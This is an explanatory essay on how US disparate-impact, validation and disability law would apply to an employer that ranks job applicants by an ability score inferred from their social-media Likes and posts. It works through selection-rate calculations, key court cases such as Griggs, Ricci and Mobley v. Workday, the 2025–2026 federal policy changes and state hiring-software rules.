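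Equalising the error rates breaks the calibration. Suppose the vendor changes the model so that it accepts 70% of the able people and 30% of the others in both groups. In group A it then accepts 35 able people and 15 others, so 70% of those accepted would pass the test. In group B it accepts 21 of each, so only 50% would pass. A "high" label is then weaker evidence of ability for someone in group B, and an employer who noticed would have a reason to distrust it.

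Calibration and equal error rates can both hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have the same pass rate. Even a perfect model would select the groups at different rates if their pass rates differed. Darlington proved a version of this result in 1971, when American psychologists were trying to define a fair test after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Hutchinson and Mitchell show that much recent work on fairness in machine learning repeats that debate, which faded by the end of the 1970s without agreement on a definition.

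The choice between calibration and equal error rates depends on which mistakes matter most. Calibration suits the employer, which wants equally good information about every applicant. Equal error rates protect able applicants from being wrongly rejected more often because their group has lower average results. The two definitions differ less when the score is accurate, but at r = 0.39 they differ widely, so an employer that calls its score "fair" tells applicants very little unless it says which definition it means.

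### What removing proxies costs

Removing group information makes a score less accurate, but the loss can be small. In the earlier example, with a d of 0.5 and two groups of equal size, subtracting each group's average from the calibrated scores lowers their correlation with the test from 0.39 to 0.30 and closes the gap between the groups' average scores. The 200 people selected would then have an average ability of about 106 instead of 108. Ability tests correlate with job performance at about 0.22 in recent data, so if the score predicts performance only through ability, the average performance of those selected would fall by about 0.03 standard deviations.

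That calculation removes only the group averages, which is hard to do by deleting features because most proxies also carry information about ability. A post about physics may make it more likely that the author is a man, but it also shows some knowledge of physics. Deleting every feature that reveals sex would therefore make the score less accurate within each sex. Tay and colleagues warn that removing features that work better for one group can reduce everyone's accuracy to that of the group the model predicts worst.

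One proposal is to train a model for both high accuracy and small differences between groups, instead of deleting features afterwards. The developer then has to decide how much accuracy to give up, and needs to know the race, sex or first language of the people in the training sample. Subtracting each group's average from its members' scores would be simpler, but American law bars employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex.

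## The disparate-impact test applied to an inferred score

American disparate-impact law began with a general intelligence test, in the Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Until 1965, Duke Power openly kept Black workers at a North Carolina power station in the labour department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the four all-white departments. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination, took effect on 2 July 1965. That day, the company began requiring new recruits to the four better-paid departments to pass two aptitude tests as well as hold a high-school diploma.

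A few months later the company let existing employees without a diploma transfer if they passed two tests. One was the Wonderlic Personnel Test, which purports to measure general intelligence, and the other covered mechanical comprehension. The company set the pass marks near the national median for high-school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, and the Supreme Court did not overturn that finding. It ruled against Duke Power because of the tests' effects and the lack of evidence supporting their use. In another case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, had found that 58% of white test takers but only 6% of Black ones passed a set of tests that included Duke Power's two. Duke Power had never studied whether the tests predicted performance. A vice president testified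 that the company thought they would improve the overall quality of the workforce, yet employees who had never taken them were doing the work satisfactorily.

Duke Power also relied on a clause in Title VII that protects "professionally developed" ability tests. Congress had added it after a hearing examiner in Illinois ruled against Motorola, which made some senators fear that the new law would forbid any test on which white applicants did better. The justices read the clause as protecting only job-related tests. They wrote that an employer's test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

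Like the Wonderlic test, an inferred ability score measures the person in the abstract, but less accurately. The Court mentioned Duke Power's history of segregation in describing the case, and the hypothetical employer has no such history. That difference would not protect the employer, because the statute now doesn't require a history of segregation.

### The three steps

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, sets out the three steps of a claim:

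1. The person complaining must demonstrate that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is job-related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

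The word "demonstrate" in the second step means that the employer must persuade the court. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court required employers only to produce some evidence of a business reason and left workers to persuade the court. Congress reversed that part of the decision, so an employer now loses if the evidence on job-relatedness is evenly balanced.

### Step one: the disparity

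The practice is easy to identify because the employer ranks applicants by one score and takes the top 20%. The rejected applicants would not have to work out which Likes or posts produced the gap. If the elements of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, the statute allows a court to treat the whole process as one practice.

The usual benchmark for the size of a disparity is the four-fifths rule, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies set out in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

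In the earlier example, two groups of 500 applicants differed by half a standard deviation in their average ability test results. The gap in the inferred score was about 0.2 standard deviations if only the trait affected the score, and about 1.3 if the applicants' traces fully revealed their group.

The smaller gap is 0.195 before rounding. Distances are in standard deviations of the whole pool's scores, and each group's scores follow a bell curve.

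- The groups' averages lie 0.0975 above and 0.0975 below the average of the pool.
- The spread within each group is √(1 − 0.0975²) = 0.995.
- The cut-off that admits 200 of the 1,000 applicants is 0.842 above the pool's average.
- For the higher-scoring group, the cut-off is (0.842 − 0.0975) ÷ 0.995 = 0.75 of its own standard deviations above its own average, and 22.7% of the group is above that.
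- For the lower-scoring group, it is (0.842 + 0.0975) ÷ 0.995 = 0.94, and 17.3% of the group is above that.
- The ratio of the selection rates is 17.3 ÷ 22.7 = 0.76.

The larger gap is 1.28 before rounding. In that case the group averages are 0.64 above and below the pool's average, the spread within each group is 0.768, and the cut-off is 0.882. The table also shows the result of ranking the same people by the ability test.

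| How the employer ranks applicants | Gap (standard deviations) | Selected from higher-scoring group | Selected from lower-scoring group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred score, only the trait matters | 0.195 | 114 (22.7%) | 86 (17.3%) | 0.76 |
| Ability test | 0.50 | 135 (27.0%) | 65 (13.0%) | 0.48 |
| Inferred score, group fully revealed | 1.28 | 188 (37.6%) | 12 (2.4%) | 0.06 |

Both versions of the inferred score fail the four-fifths rule. One fails narrowly, with a ratio of 0.76, while the other has a ratio of 0.06, lower than the ratio of about 0.10 (6 ÷ 58) in the EEOC's Wonderlic case. When an employer selects only 20% of applicants, a gap of about 0.16 standard deviations between group averages is enough to fail, because small differences in averages become much larger differences among the top scorers.

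A gap in average ability isn't necessary either. In the earlier example of two equally able groups whose scores differed only in accuracy, the employer selected 138 people from one group and 62 from the other, a ratio of 0.45.

The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, and the EEOC allows exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. With 1,000 applicants, chance would produce a split as uneven as 114 to 86 only about 3% of the time. With 100 applicants, the same rates would give a split of about 11 to 9, which could easily be due to chance.

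The employer may not know its applicants' race, since it bought only a score. Not knowing wouldn't protect it under the Guidelines, which call for records of selection rates by sex, race and ethnic group. If an employer has kept none and a group is underrepresented in its workforce, the agencies may infer that the selection process had an adverse impact.

### Step two: job-relatedness

Title VII does not define "job related" or "business necessity". Since 1978, the Uniform Guidelines have supplied the usual method of proving both. The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), and the Office of Legal Counsel considers their validation rules unlawful. Under the Guidelines, an employer can validate a selection procedure in three ways.

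| Kind of validity | What the employer must show | Can it support the inferred score? |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | Scores predict, or correlate significantly with, important elements of job performance | Yes, with a study of people doing the job |
| Content | The procedure is a representative sample of the work, like a typing test for a typist | No |
| Construct | The procedure measures a characteristic that is important for success in the job | Only with evidence that the score measures ability, and that ability matters in this job |

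An employer can't use content validity to justify the score, both because liking a page or captioning a photograph is not part of an office job and because the vendor says the score measures cognitive ability. Corada's *Technical standards for content validity studies* reprints a provision that bars employers from using content validity to justify procedures that purport to measure traits such as intelligence, aptitude or personality.

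An employer could defend a score named "ability" on construct validity, but this requires more evidence than the criterion-related route. The employer would have to show that the score measures ability rather than schooling or fluency in English, which studies of inferred scores have rarely tested. The Guidelines also call for criterion-related evidence linking the trait to the work.

That leaves a criterion-related study, in which the employer compares people's scores with how well they do the job. The employer must first review the job to find out what good performance is. It then needs to measure performance, for example by output, error rates, absenteeism or ratings from supervisors, who must not know the scores. The people studied should resemble the applicants the employer can expect, including in race and sex. The EEOC generally requires a correlation strong enough that chance would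 produce it no more than one time in twenty. It also warns that weights chosen to fit one sample best can inflate the results, and recommends a large sample or cross-validation.

A criterion-related study doesn't have to show that the score measures ability, so anything else in the posts that predicts performance also counts in the score's favor. This helps the employer, but it means a score could be validated because it predicts performance through family income or race.

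The hypothetical employer has done no such study and has only the vendor's claims. Under the Guidelines, an employer can't assume a procedure is valid because of its name, descriptive label, promotional literature, testimonials or how often other employers use it. It may rely on someone else's validity study, but only if the people in that study did substantially the same work. The study must also have tested whether the procedure was fair to each race, sex and ethnic group relevant to the employer's labour market. If the employer can't yet do its own study, it may temporarily use one without that test. The research on Likes and posts compared scores with intelligence tests, not with job performance, so the employer can't rely on it. Like Duke Power, the employer would be using a test it hasn't shown to be related to the job.

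Some requirements are hard to meet with any score from digital traces. Employers should administer and score their procedures under standardised conditions, but applicants post on different subjects and sites, for different readers. Employers should also give people a reasonable opportunity to retake a test. Applicants can't redo years of posts, and they won't ask for a retest if they don't know they were scored.

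The employer may also need stronger evidence to rank applicants by the score than to use it as a pass-or-fail screen, if ranking has a greater adverse impact. Suppose the employer instead used the score only to reject the bottom 20%. With the smaller gap, 82.7% of one group and 77.3% of the other would pass, a ratio of 0.93, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. With the larger gap, the rates would be 97.6% and 62.4%, a ratio of 0.64, which doesn't.

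### How well ability predicts performance

The employer could commission a study. Whether it would succeed depends on how closely ability is related to job performance, which psychologists still dispute.

Most of the dispute is about range restriction. Researchers usually have performance data only for people who were hired, whose scores tend to be higher and more similar than those of all applicants. Suppose the inferred score correlates at 0.12 with performance across all 1,000 applicants. Among the 200 with the highest scores, the correlation would be only about 0.06, because their scores differ so little. Researchers therefore adjust observed correlations upwards to estimate the correlation among all applicants. They also adjust for unreliable measures of performance, since two supervisors often rate the same worker differently.

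For two decades the standard validity estimate for ability tests was 0.51, from Schmidt and Hunter (1998). Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) lowered it to 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, arguing that earlier researchers had adjusted too much for range restriction. In many of the original studies, employers had tested existing employees whom they had hired by other means, so there was less reason to think that selection had narrowed the range of test scores. Structured interviews ranked above ability tests in the revised estimates, at 0.42.

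Several psychologists, including Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) and Oh, Le and Roth (2023), objected that the new estimate adjusts too little. Employers choose staff using education, interviews and other information related to ability, and workers who perform badly often leave or lose their jobs. Existing staff may therefore vary less in ability than applicants, even if they weren't tested when hired. Data on how much applicants' and employees' scores vary in the same jobs could settle the disagreement, but many of the old studies didn't report them.

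The still lower estimate of 0.22 comes from *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability*, in which Sackett and a different set of colleagues combined 113 studies from this century, covering 40,740 workers. The average correlation in those studies was 0.16 before adjustment, so only a very large adjustment for range restriction would raise it to 0.51. The estimate of 0.31 came from twentieth-century studies, so 0.31 and 0.22 may each be right for their period.

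If the inferred score predicts performance only through ability, each estimate implies a different validity for the score.

| Estimate for ability tests | Expected validity of the inferred score | Share of variation in performance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 (1998) | 0.39 × 0.51 = 0.20 | 4% |
| 0.31 (2022) | 0.39 × 0.31 = 0.12 | 1.5% |
| 0.22 (this century's data) | 0.39 × 0.22 = 0.09 | 0.7% |

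On the middle estimate, the 200 people with the highest inferred scores would perform about 0.17 standard deviations better than the average applicant. If an ability test were used instead, the figure would be 0.43.

A correlation of 0.12 is also hard to prove. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the employer would need scores and performance measures for about 540 staff hired without using the score. If it studied only people hired for their high scores, it would need roughly 2,400.

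The employer could argue that even a small correlation makes the score worth using, because the score costs almost nothing and the employer hires hundreds of people a year. The EEOC sets no minimum correlation, so 0.12 would not automatically fail. But courts and regulators look closely at a procedure that has a low correlation and a large adverse impact, and at an employer's reliance on a single instrument that relates to only one of many aspects of a job. A court might accept a well-designed study showing a correlation of 0.12 if the ratio of selection rates was 0.76. It would be much less likely to accept the study if the ratio was 0.06, because the employer would be excluding almost all of one group for a gain it could barely measure.

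### Step three: a less harmful alternative

Even if the employer proves that the score is job-related, the rejected applicants can win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt. Under the Guidelines, an employer should already have looked for such alternatives as part of its validity study.

An ordinary ability test would be a strong alternative to the version of the score that reveals group membership, because it predicts performance better (0.31 against 0.12) and has a much smaller impact (an impact ratio of 0.48 against 0.06). It fails as an alternative to the version in which only the trait matters, because its impact is larger. That version has less impact partly because it predicts performance weakly, which makes it closer to a lottery, and a lottery would select both groups equally.

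Structured interviews are a more promising alternative to either version, since they have higher estimated validity and usually smaller racial gaps than ability tests. An employer can also use a work sample, such as drafting a reply to a customer's complaint, and justify it by content validity. But a work sample that requires a lot of reading and reasoning can produce gaps close to those on an ability test.

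The employer would reply that interviewing 1,000 people is expensive. The Supreme Court treated cost as relevant in *Wards Cove*, and the Office of Legal Counsel argues that a more expensive alternative is not equally effective. That argument is weaker against an online test or a short work sample that software can mark. The employer could also interview fewer people, chosen at random or by a broad screen that passes most applicants.

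Another alternative is the same vendor's model with the group information removed. In the earlier example, removing the difference between the groups' averages lowered the score's correlation with ability from 0.39 to 0.30. Its expected validity would then fall from 0.12 to 0.09, and the two groups would have equal selection rates. The employer could argue that 0.09 is not "equally effective", but few validity studies are large enough to distinguish 0.09 from 0.12. It is harder to say whether a developer can lawfully remove the difference.

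### Two limits on repairing the score

An employer that finds a gap can't correct for it by adjusting scores by group. The U.S. Code (2011) prohibits adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, using different cut-off scores or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added the ban in 1991, after the federal employment service had spent years reporting job seekers' results as percentiles within their own racial group.

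Subtracting each group's average from its members' scores is this kind of adjustment. So is taking the top 100 people from each group, which, with the larger gap, would mean a cut-off of about 107.5 points for one group and 100 for the other.

A vendor might argue that a score computed from posts isn't a "test", because nobody took one. That argument would make it harder for an employer to claim the protection that Title VII gives to professionally developed ability tests. Even if the argument succeeded, treating applicants differently by race would still violate Title VII's ban on intentional discrimination.

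The law is less clear on whether a developer may train a model to produce smaller gaps between groups, as some researchers propose. The finished model would apply one formula to everybody and would not need to know any applicant's race. On one view, this is no different from choosing test questions carefully. On the other, the developer has set the weights to change the racial balance of the results, and the Office of Legal Counsel treats even race-neutral measures with that purpose as intentional discrimination. An employer takes less legal risk by removing a feature because it has nothing to do with the job, such as a Like for a cosmetics shop, than by removing one only because of its effect on a group.

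*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limits what an employer can do once it has test results. The city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters written and oral promotion exams, and minority candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates. The city feared a disparate-impact claim and threw out the results, so firefighters who had passed, nearly all of them white, sued.

The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. It held that discarding results because of the candidates' race is discrimination unless the employer has a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A ratio well below four-fifths established only the first step of a disparate-impact claim. The city also needed strong evidence that the examinations weren't job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact. It had strong evidence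 of neither, partly because the company that wrote the examinations had studied the jobs in detail first.

If the hypothetical employer saw 188 people selected from one group and 12 from the other and abandoned the ranking, it would be in a stronger legal position than New Haven was in *Ricci*. It has no validity study, which is good evidence that it couldn't defend the score. It could also reject the score for reasons unrelated to race, such as rankings that change depending on which profile the vendor reads. But if it had paid for a sound validity study, *Ricci* would make it harder to abandon the ranking after seeing who was selected.

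The Court said in *Ricci* that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Before any applicant has a claim to a place on the list, the employer can ask the vendor for selection rates and validity evidence from a trial on other people, and decide whether to use the score.

### Disability

Disability law has its own rules on testing, which the Uniform Guidelines don't cover. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, an employer may not use a test or other selection criterion that screens out, or tends to screen out, people with disabilities unless it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The wording resembles Title VII's, but it protects individuals as well as groups. An applicant with dyslexia can bring a claim by showing that the score screened them out because of their dyslexia, without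 comparing selection rates.

That difference matters because group statistics would rarely reveal the problem. If 20 of the 1,000 applicants had dyslexia and the model underestimated each of them by 10 points, as in the earlier example, the employer would probably select none of them. Without that error, it would select about four. Few employers would notice, since most applicants don't disclose the condition.

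The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to choose and give tests so that they measure the skill in question and not an applicant's impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills, unless the test is meant to measure those skills. An employer would break this rule by using a model that lowers its estimate of someone's cognitive ability because a hand tremor slows their typing. Employers must also make reasonable accommodations, such as extra time or a different format. Applicants normally have to ask for these, which they can't do if they don't know they are being assessed.

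The rule on medical examinations is stricter. Before making a job offer, an employer may not require a medical examination or ask whether an applicant has a disability, even if it can prove that the answer would predict performance. After an offer, it may require an examination if it requires one of everyone entering the same kind of job. Under the EEOC's guidance, an employer also may not ask a third party, such as a vendor, for health information that it couldn't ask the applicant for. A vendor's report that flagged signs of depression in someone's posts would therefore create a problem even if the employer had wanted only an ability score.

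Whether the ability score is a medical examination depends on what it reveals and what its makers designed it for. The EEOC defines a medical examination as a procedure that seeks information about physical or mental impairments or health. Ordinary ability tests generally fall outside this definition, but in *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005) a federal appeals court held that a personality inventory was a medical examination because it was designed partly to reveal mental illness. The court reached this conclusion even though the company had used the inventory only to assess employees who wanted promotion and had not asked a psychologist to interpret the results.

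A score based on the vocabulary of someone's posts resembles an ordinary ability test, but one based on how they type is closer to the inventory in *Karraker*, because researchers use the same kind of keyboard data to study mood disorders and cognitive impairment. If the vendor also sold its typing model to clinics as a screen for cognitive impairment, an applicant would have a strong argument that the employer had given a medical examination before making an offer.

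## Who can bring a disparate-impact case in the United States

Title VII allows both the government and the people harmed to bring disparate-impact cases. The EEOC can sue private employers, and the Justice Department can sue state and local governments. Both have been withdrawing from these cases since 2025, so an applicant rejected because of the score could have a strong claim and still find no federal agency willing to pursue it. That leaves rejected applicants, their lawyers and the states to bring these cases.

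### The federal retreat

President Trump's Executive Order 14281, of 23 April 2025, told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws to the extent that they impose disparate-impact liability. The Justice Department quotes the order's objection that such liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. An employer can rebut that presumption by proving that its practice is job-related, so the dispute is over how hard the proof should be. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact.

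In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programmes receiving federal money. Congress never wrote disparate impact into Title VI, so the doctrine existed there only in agency regulations. The Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals could not sue to enforce those regulations. An agency could therefore end disparate-impact liability in the programmes it funds by removing the doctrine from its own regulations, and another department did so in May 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

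Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so no agency can remove it. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding, reinterpreted the statute instead. The office argues that nearly every hiring requirement affects some groups more than others, so liability for unequal results gives employers a reason to adjust those results by race. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and in the office's view it also forbids the government to pressure employers into doing so.

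Justice Antonin Scalia made much the same argument in a separate opinion in *Ricci*, the New Haven firefighters' case. The Office of Legal Counsel also cites *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act to impose liability only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The office reads Title VII the same way, treating a disparity as relevant only as a way to expose hidden intent.

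Disparate-impact liability does put pressure on employers. New Haven threw out its examination results because it feared a lawsuit. But an employer can also respond to a disparity by validating its test or choosing a better one. The Office of Legal Counsel objects to race-neutral changes meant to alter the racial balance. That objection is hard to reconcile with the statute, which makes an employer liable for refusing an equally effective practice with less disparate impact. On the Office's reading, an employer that adopted such a practice to reduce the impact would be discriminating, even though Congress asked employers to do this.

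### The three limits, applied to the score

An Office of Legal Counsel opinion places three limits on disparate-impact claims, and the first would help the employer most. The employer could establish business necessity by showing only that its practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The Uniform Guidelines would require evidence that the score predicts job performance, but under the opinion the employer might need only a plausible explanation of why ability matters in an office.

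The second limit requires applicants to prove that the practice caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices. The employer made this easy to prove by ranking everyone on one score and taking the top 20%. It might argue that the gap comes from unequal schooling, for which it isn't responsible. But the Supreme Court linked the gap in *Griggs* to segregated schools and still ruled against Duke Power, so a court that accepted this argument would depart from the case that created the doctrine.

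Under the third limit, applicants must identify an alternative that has less impact and serves the employer's purposes just as well, including on cost. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the applicants lose. An employer using the version of the score that fully reveals group membership might still lose, because an ordinary ability test is a better predictor and has a much smaller impact. The employer could dispute only the price, and online ability tests are cheap.

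The version of the score that depends only on the trait would probably survive a disparate-impact challenge. The main alternatives, structured interviews and work samples, cost more, and an employer can nearly always argue about their cost.

### Does the presumption cover a score that tested nobody?

The Office of Legal Counsel lists practices it presumes are job-related: background checks, aptitude tests, knowledge-based tests, SAT scores, high-school graduation requirements and blind auditions. A vendor selling an "ability" score will want the score treated as one of these practices.

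The list only gives examples, which strengthens the case for including the score. Under the opinion, employment practices in general are presumptively job-related, and only irrational or arbitrary ones can create liability. The employer therefore needn't prove that its score is an aptitude test. It could cite the correlation of 0.39 between Likes and intelligence scores, and the correlation between intelligence and job performance, to argue that a link between Likes and job performance is plausible.

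The case against starts from the fact that an employer can check the results of the listed practices, whether a person sits an aptitude test, finishes school or auditions behind a screen. Psychologists have also compared aptitude tests with job performance for about a century. A score computed from posts is named after the same trait but lacks that evidence, so calling it an aptitude test assumes what the vendor ought to prove. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC under President Biden, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question for any screening device, including software that scores résumés, is "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

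Some inferred scores might be arbitrary even by the opinion's standard. In the audit of Humantic AI, for example, the scores from people's LinkedIn profiles bore little relation to the scores from their résumés. An employer would struggle to call a ranking rational if using a different document about the same people could reverse it. Applicants would have to get that evidence from the vendor, though, and under a presumption they would need it before the employer had to produce anything. A court that accepted the opinion would probably apply the presumption to a stable score with a weak but real correlation.

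### Why the courts may not follow

The opinion binds federal agencies but not judges. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told courts to interpret statutes without deferring to an agency's reading. The Office of Legal Counsel cites that case against the EEOC's Guidelines, but the ruling applies equally to the office's own opinion.

The opinion is also hard to reconcile with the statute's wording. Title VII requires the employer to prove that a practice is job-related "for the position in question". A presumption that aptitude tests are job-related would relieve the employer of that burden without any reference to the position. It would also have changed the result in *Griggs*, where Duke Power lost because it had never shown that its aptitude tests and diploma requirement were related to the work. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that Duke Power's history of segregation created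 a serious risk of intentional discrimination. However, the Supreme Court accepted the finding that Duke Power had no discriminatory intent and said that this did not make the tests lawful.

The opinion quotes *Wards Cove* for the rule that the cost of an alternative is relevant. But in 1991 Congress told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Supreme Court decided *Wards Cove*. The employer could still argue that cost is relevant by citing *Watson* (1988), but only four justices, not a majority, took that position.

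The opinion matters in court mainly because the Supreme Court might agree with it. An employer sued by rejected applicants can raise the same constitutional argument and cite *Callais* as a recent precedent. Until the Court decides such a case, lower courts must apply the 1991 statute and the decisions interpreting it.

Federal disparate-impact claims based on age or disability are more secure. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion expressly leaves age claims alone, because the Constitution treats distinctions by age much less strictly than distinctions by race. That could matter a good deal for an inferred score, since Facebook Likes predicted users' age much better than their intelligence. But age law gives employers an easier defence, because they need only prove that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The disability rules on tests that screen people out come from a separate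 statute, which the opinion doesn't interpret.

### What is left of the Uniform Guidelines

Two of the four agencies that issued the Guidelines in 1978 have since dropped them. OPM, the federal personnel office and successor to one of the four, removed them from its hiring rules on 31 July 2026. It still requires federal selection methods to be job-related, professionally developed and based on a sound job analysis. A federal agency that ranked applicants by their Likes would have trouble meeting that requirement, even though the government now thinks private employers need to show much less.

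The Labor Department followed in August with a rule that took effect on 26 October. HR Daily Advisor reports that the rule removed the department's version of the Guidelines and its regulations under Executive Order 11246, an order on discrimination by federal contractors that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The EEOC's version of the Guidelines matters most to private employers, and it is close to repeal. In its July 2026 agenda, the agency projected a final rule in November, without a public comment period, and an effective date in January 2027. The EEOC sent the rule to the White House office that reviews regulations on 16 October, according to DirectEmployers, an employer association. It had apparently not published the rule by early December, so its Guidelines were still in effect then.

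The rule would repeal the Guidelines' instructions on validation. A separate proposal covers the duty to keep records of validation and of selection rates by race, sex and ethnic group.

The employer in the example would gain less from repeal than it might expect. The National Law Review notes that employers used the Guidelines as an accepted way to prove their defence, and that the statute itself puts the burden of proving that defence on them. Repeal would remove an official standard that helps employers with good validation studies, but an employer with no study would still have to persuade a judge that its score was job-related. Judges may also keep using the Guidelines' principles, which rest on decades of court decisions and professional standards.

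The EEOC is also giving up information that would help it find such cases. On 8 December 2026 it voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Investigators had used the reports since 1966 to decide which employers to examine. Andrea Lucas, the EEOC's chair, says the agency can still subpoena the data during an investigation. But an investigator needs a reason to open an investigation, and applicants who don't know that software scored them are unlikely to complain.

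### What a private suit involves

A rejected applicant must file a charge with the EEOC before suing, even if the agency does not intend to investigate it. The deadline is 180 days after the rejection, or 300 days in the many states with their own enforcement agency. The EEOC then issues a notice that gives the applicant 90 days to sue. Most of the employer's rejected applicants would miss the first deadline because nobody told them about the score.

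A disparate-impact case may not involve enough money to attract a lawyer. Title VII allows punitive damages and damages for emotional harm only for intentional discrimination. People who win a disparate-impact case can get lost wages, a court order changing the practice, and their lawyers' fees.

In the example with the smaller gap, the employer selected 114 of 500 applicants from one group and 86 of 500 from the other. Equal selection rates would have given each group 100 jobs, so the second group lost 14. If each of those jobs paid $5,000 a year more than the applicants earned elsewhere, the loss would be $70,000 a year. Nobody could say which 14 people would have been hired, so a court might divide the sum among all 414 who were rejected, giving each about $170 a year. With the larger gap, the second group lost 88 jobs, and the same method would give each of its 488 rejected members about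 $900 a year. Proving either case would require statisticians, psychologists and a long legal dispute over access to the vendor's data.

A single score used on everyone makes it easier for applicants to sue together. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court blocked a huge class action because local managers had made the disputed decisions in their own ways. The Court gave a biased test used on all applicants as an example of something that would have linked the claims. The economics of a lawsuit also change if applicants can sue the vendor, because its software may have scored people for hundreds of employers.

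### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading case on whether a vendor can be liable is *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court in San Francisco. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

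Workday replied that it sells software and that its customers do the hiring. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue. Federal discrimination law covers an employer's "agents", and Lin found it plausible that Workday was one, because its customers had allegedly handed it the traditional job of rejecting applicants. She contrasted Workday's role with that of a simple tool such as a spreadsheet, which only carries out the employer's instructions. The EEOC, then led by Burrows, had filed a brief supporting Mobley's right to sue.

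In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, so applicants aged 40 or over who were rejected can choose to join. Workday had told the court that its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period in question. It objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people, and Lin answered that the group's size was no reason to withhold notice from those affected.

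These rulings settle who can be sued and who can join the case. They don't establish that Workday's software discriminates, which Workday denies. Workday can also ask the court to break up the collective after the evidence has been gathered. Two federal appeals courts have held that the age law's disparate-impact rule protects employees but not applicants. Their decisions don't bind the court in San Francisco, but the largest part of the case could end if an appeals court agreed with them.

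The employer's vendor resembles Workday in some respects. It assesses applicants itself, using a model that the employer can't inspect, and an applicant outside the top 20% never reaches a human reader. But the employer chose the cut-off and could have ignored the score, so the vendor would argue that it only supplied information. That argument would be stronger if recruiters read each application and used the score as one factor among several. Suing the vendor wouldn't release the employer, which is liable for its selection practices no matter who designed them. Another recent suit, against the hiring-software company Eightfold, relies on consumer-reporting law instead of discrimination law.

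### States and cities

State agencies can bring the cases that the EEOC no longer wants, and some states now have rules written for hiring software.

| Place | What the rule does | Start |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Requires a yearly independent bias audit, a published summary and notice to candidates | Enforced from July 2023 |
| California | Applies the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems | October 2025 |
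| New Jersey | Sets out disparate-impact standards, including for automated hiring tools | December 2025 |
| Illinois | Bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and requires notice | January 2026 |
| Colorado | Replaces a broad 2024 law on AI discrimination with a narrower one based on notice and explanation | January 2027 |

California's rules apply most directly to the inferred score. They cover systems that analyse applicant data acquired from third parties, which includes Likes and posts collected by a vendor. Employers must keep the data for four years, so a rejected applicant who learns of the score late may still be able to get it. The rules also make an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, relevant to a claim. An employer that relied only on the vendor's marketing would have no testing to cite. The definition of an employer's agent includes those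 who screen applicants with such systems, which gives Californians a clearer basis for Mobley's argument that the vendor is the employer's agent.

Illinois also bars employers from using ZIP codes (US postcodes) as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic. The statute doesn't mention Likes, although many of them reveal race better than an address does. Anyone challenging a model that relied on Likes would have to use the law's general ban on discriminatory effects.

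New York City's law is the best known, but its audit could miss a disparity among the people an employer selects. For tools that produce a score, the auditor calculates the share of each group scoring above the median and divides each share by the highest one. In the smaller-gap version of the example, 53.9% of one group and 46.1% of the other would score above the median, so the employer would publish a ratio of 0.86, above four-fifths. But the employer selects only the top 20%, where the ratio is 0.76. With the larger gap, the audit ratio would be 0.25, compared with 0.06 among those selected.

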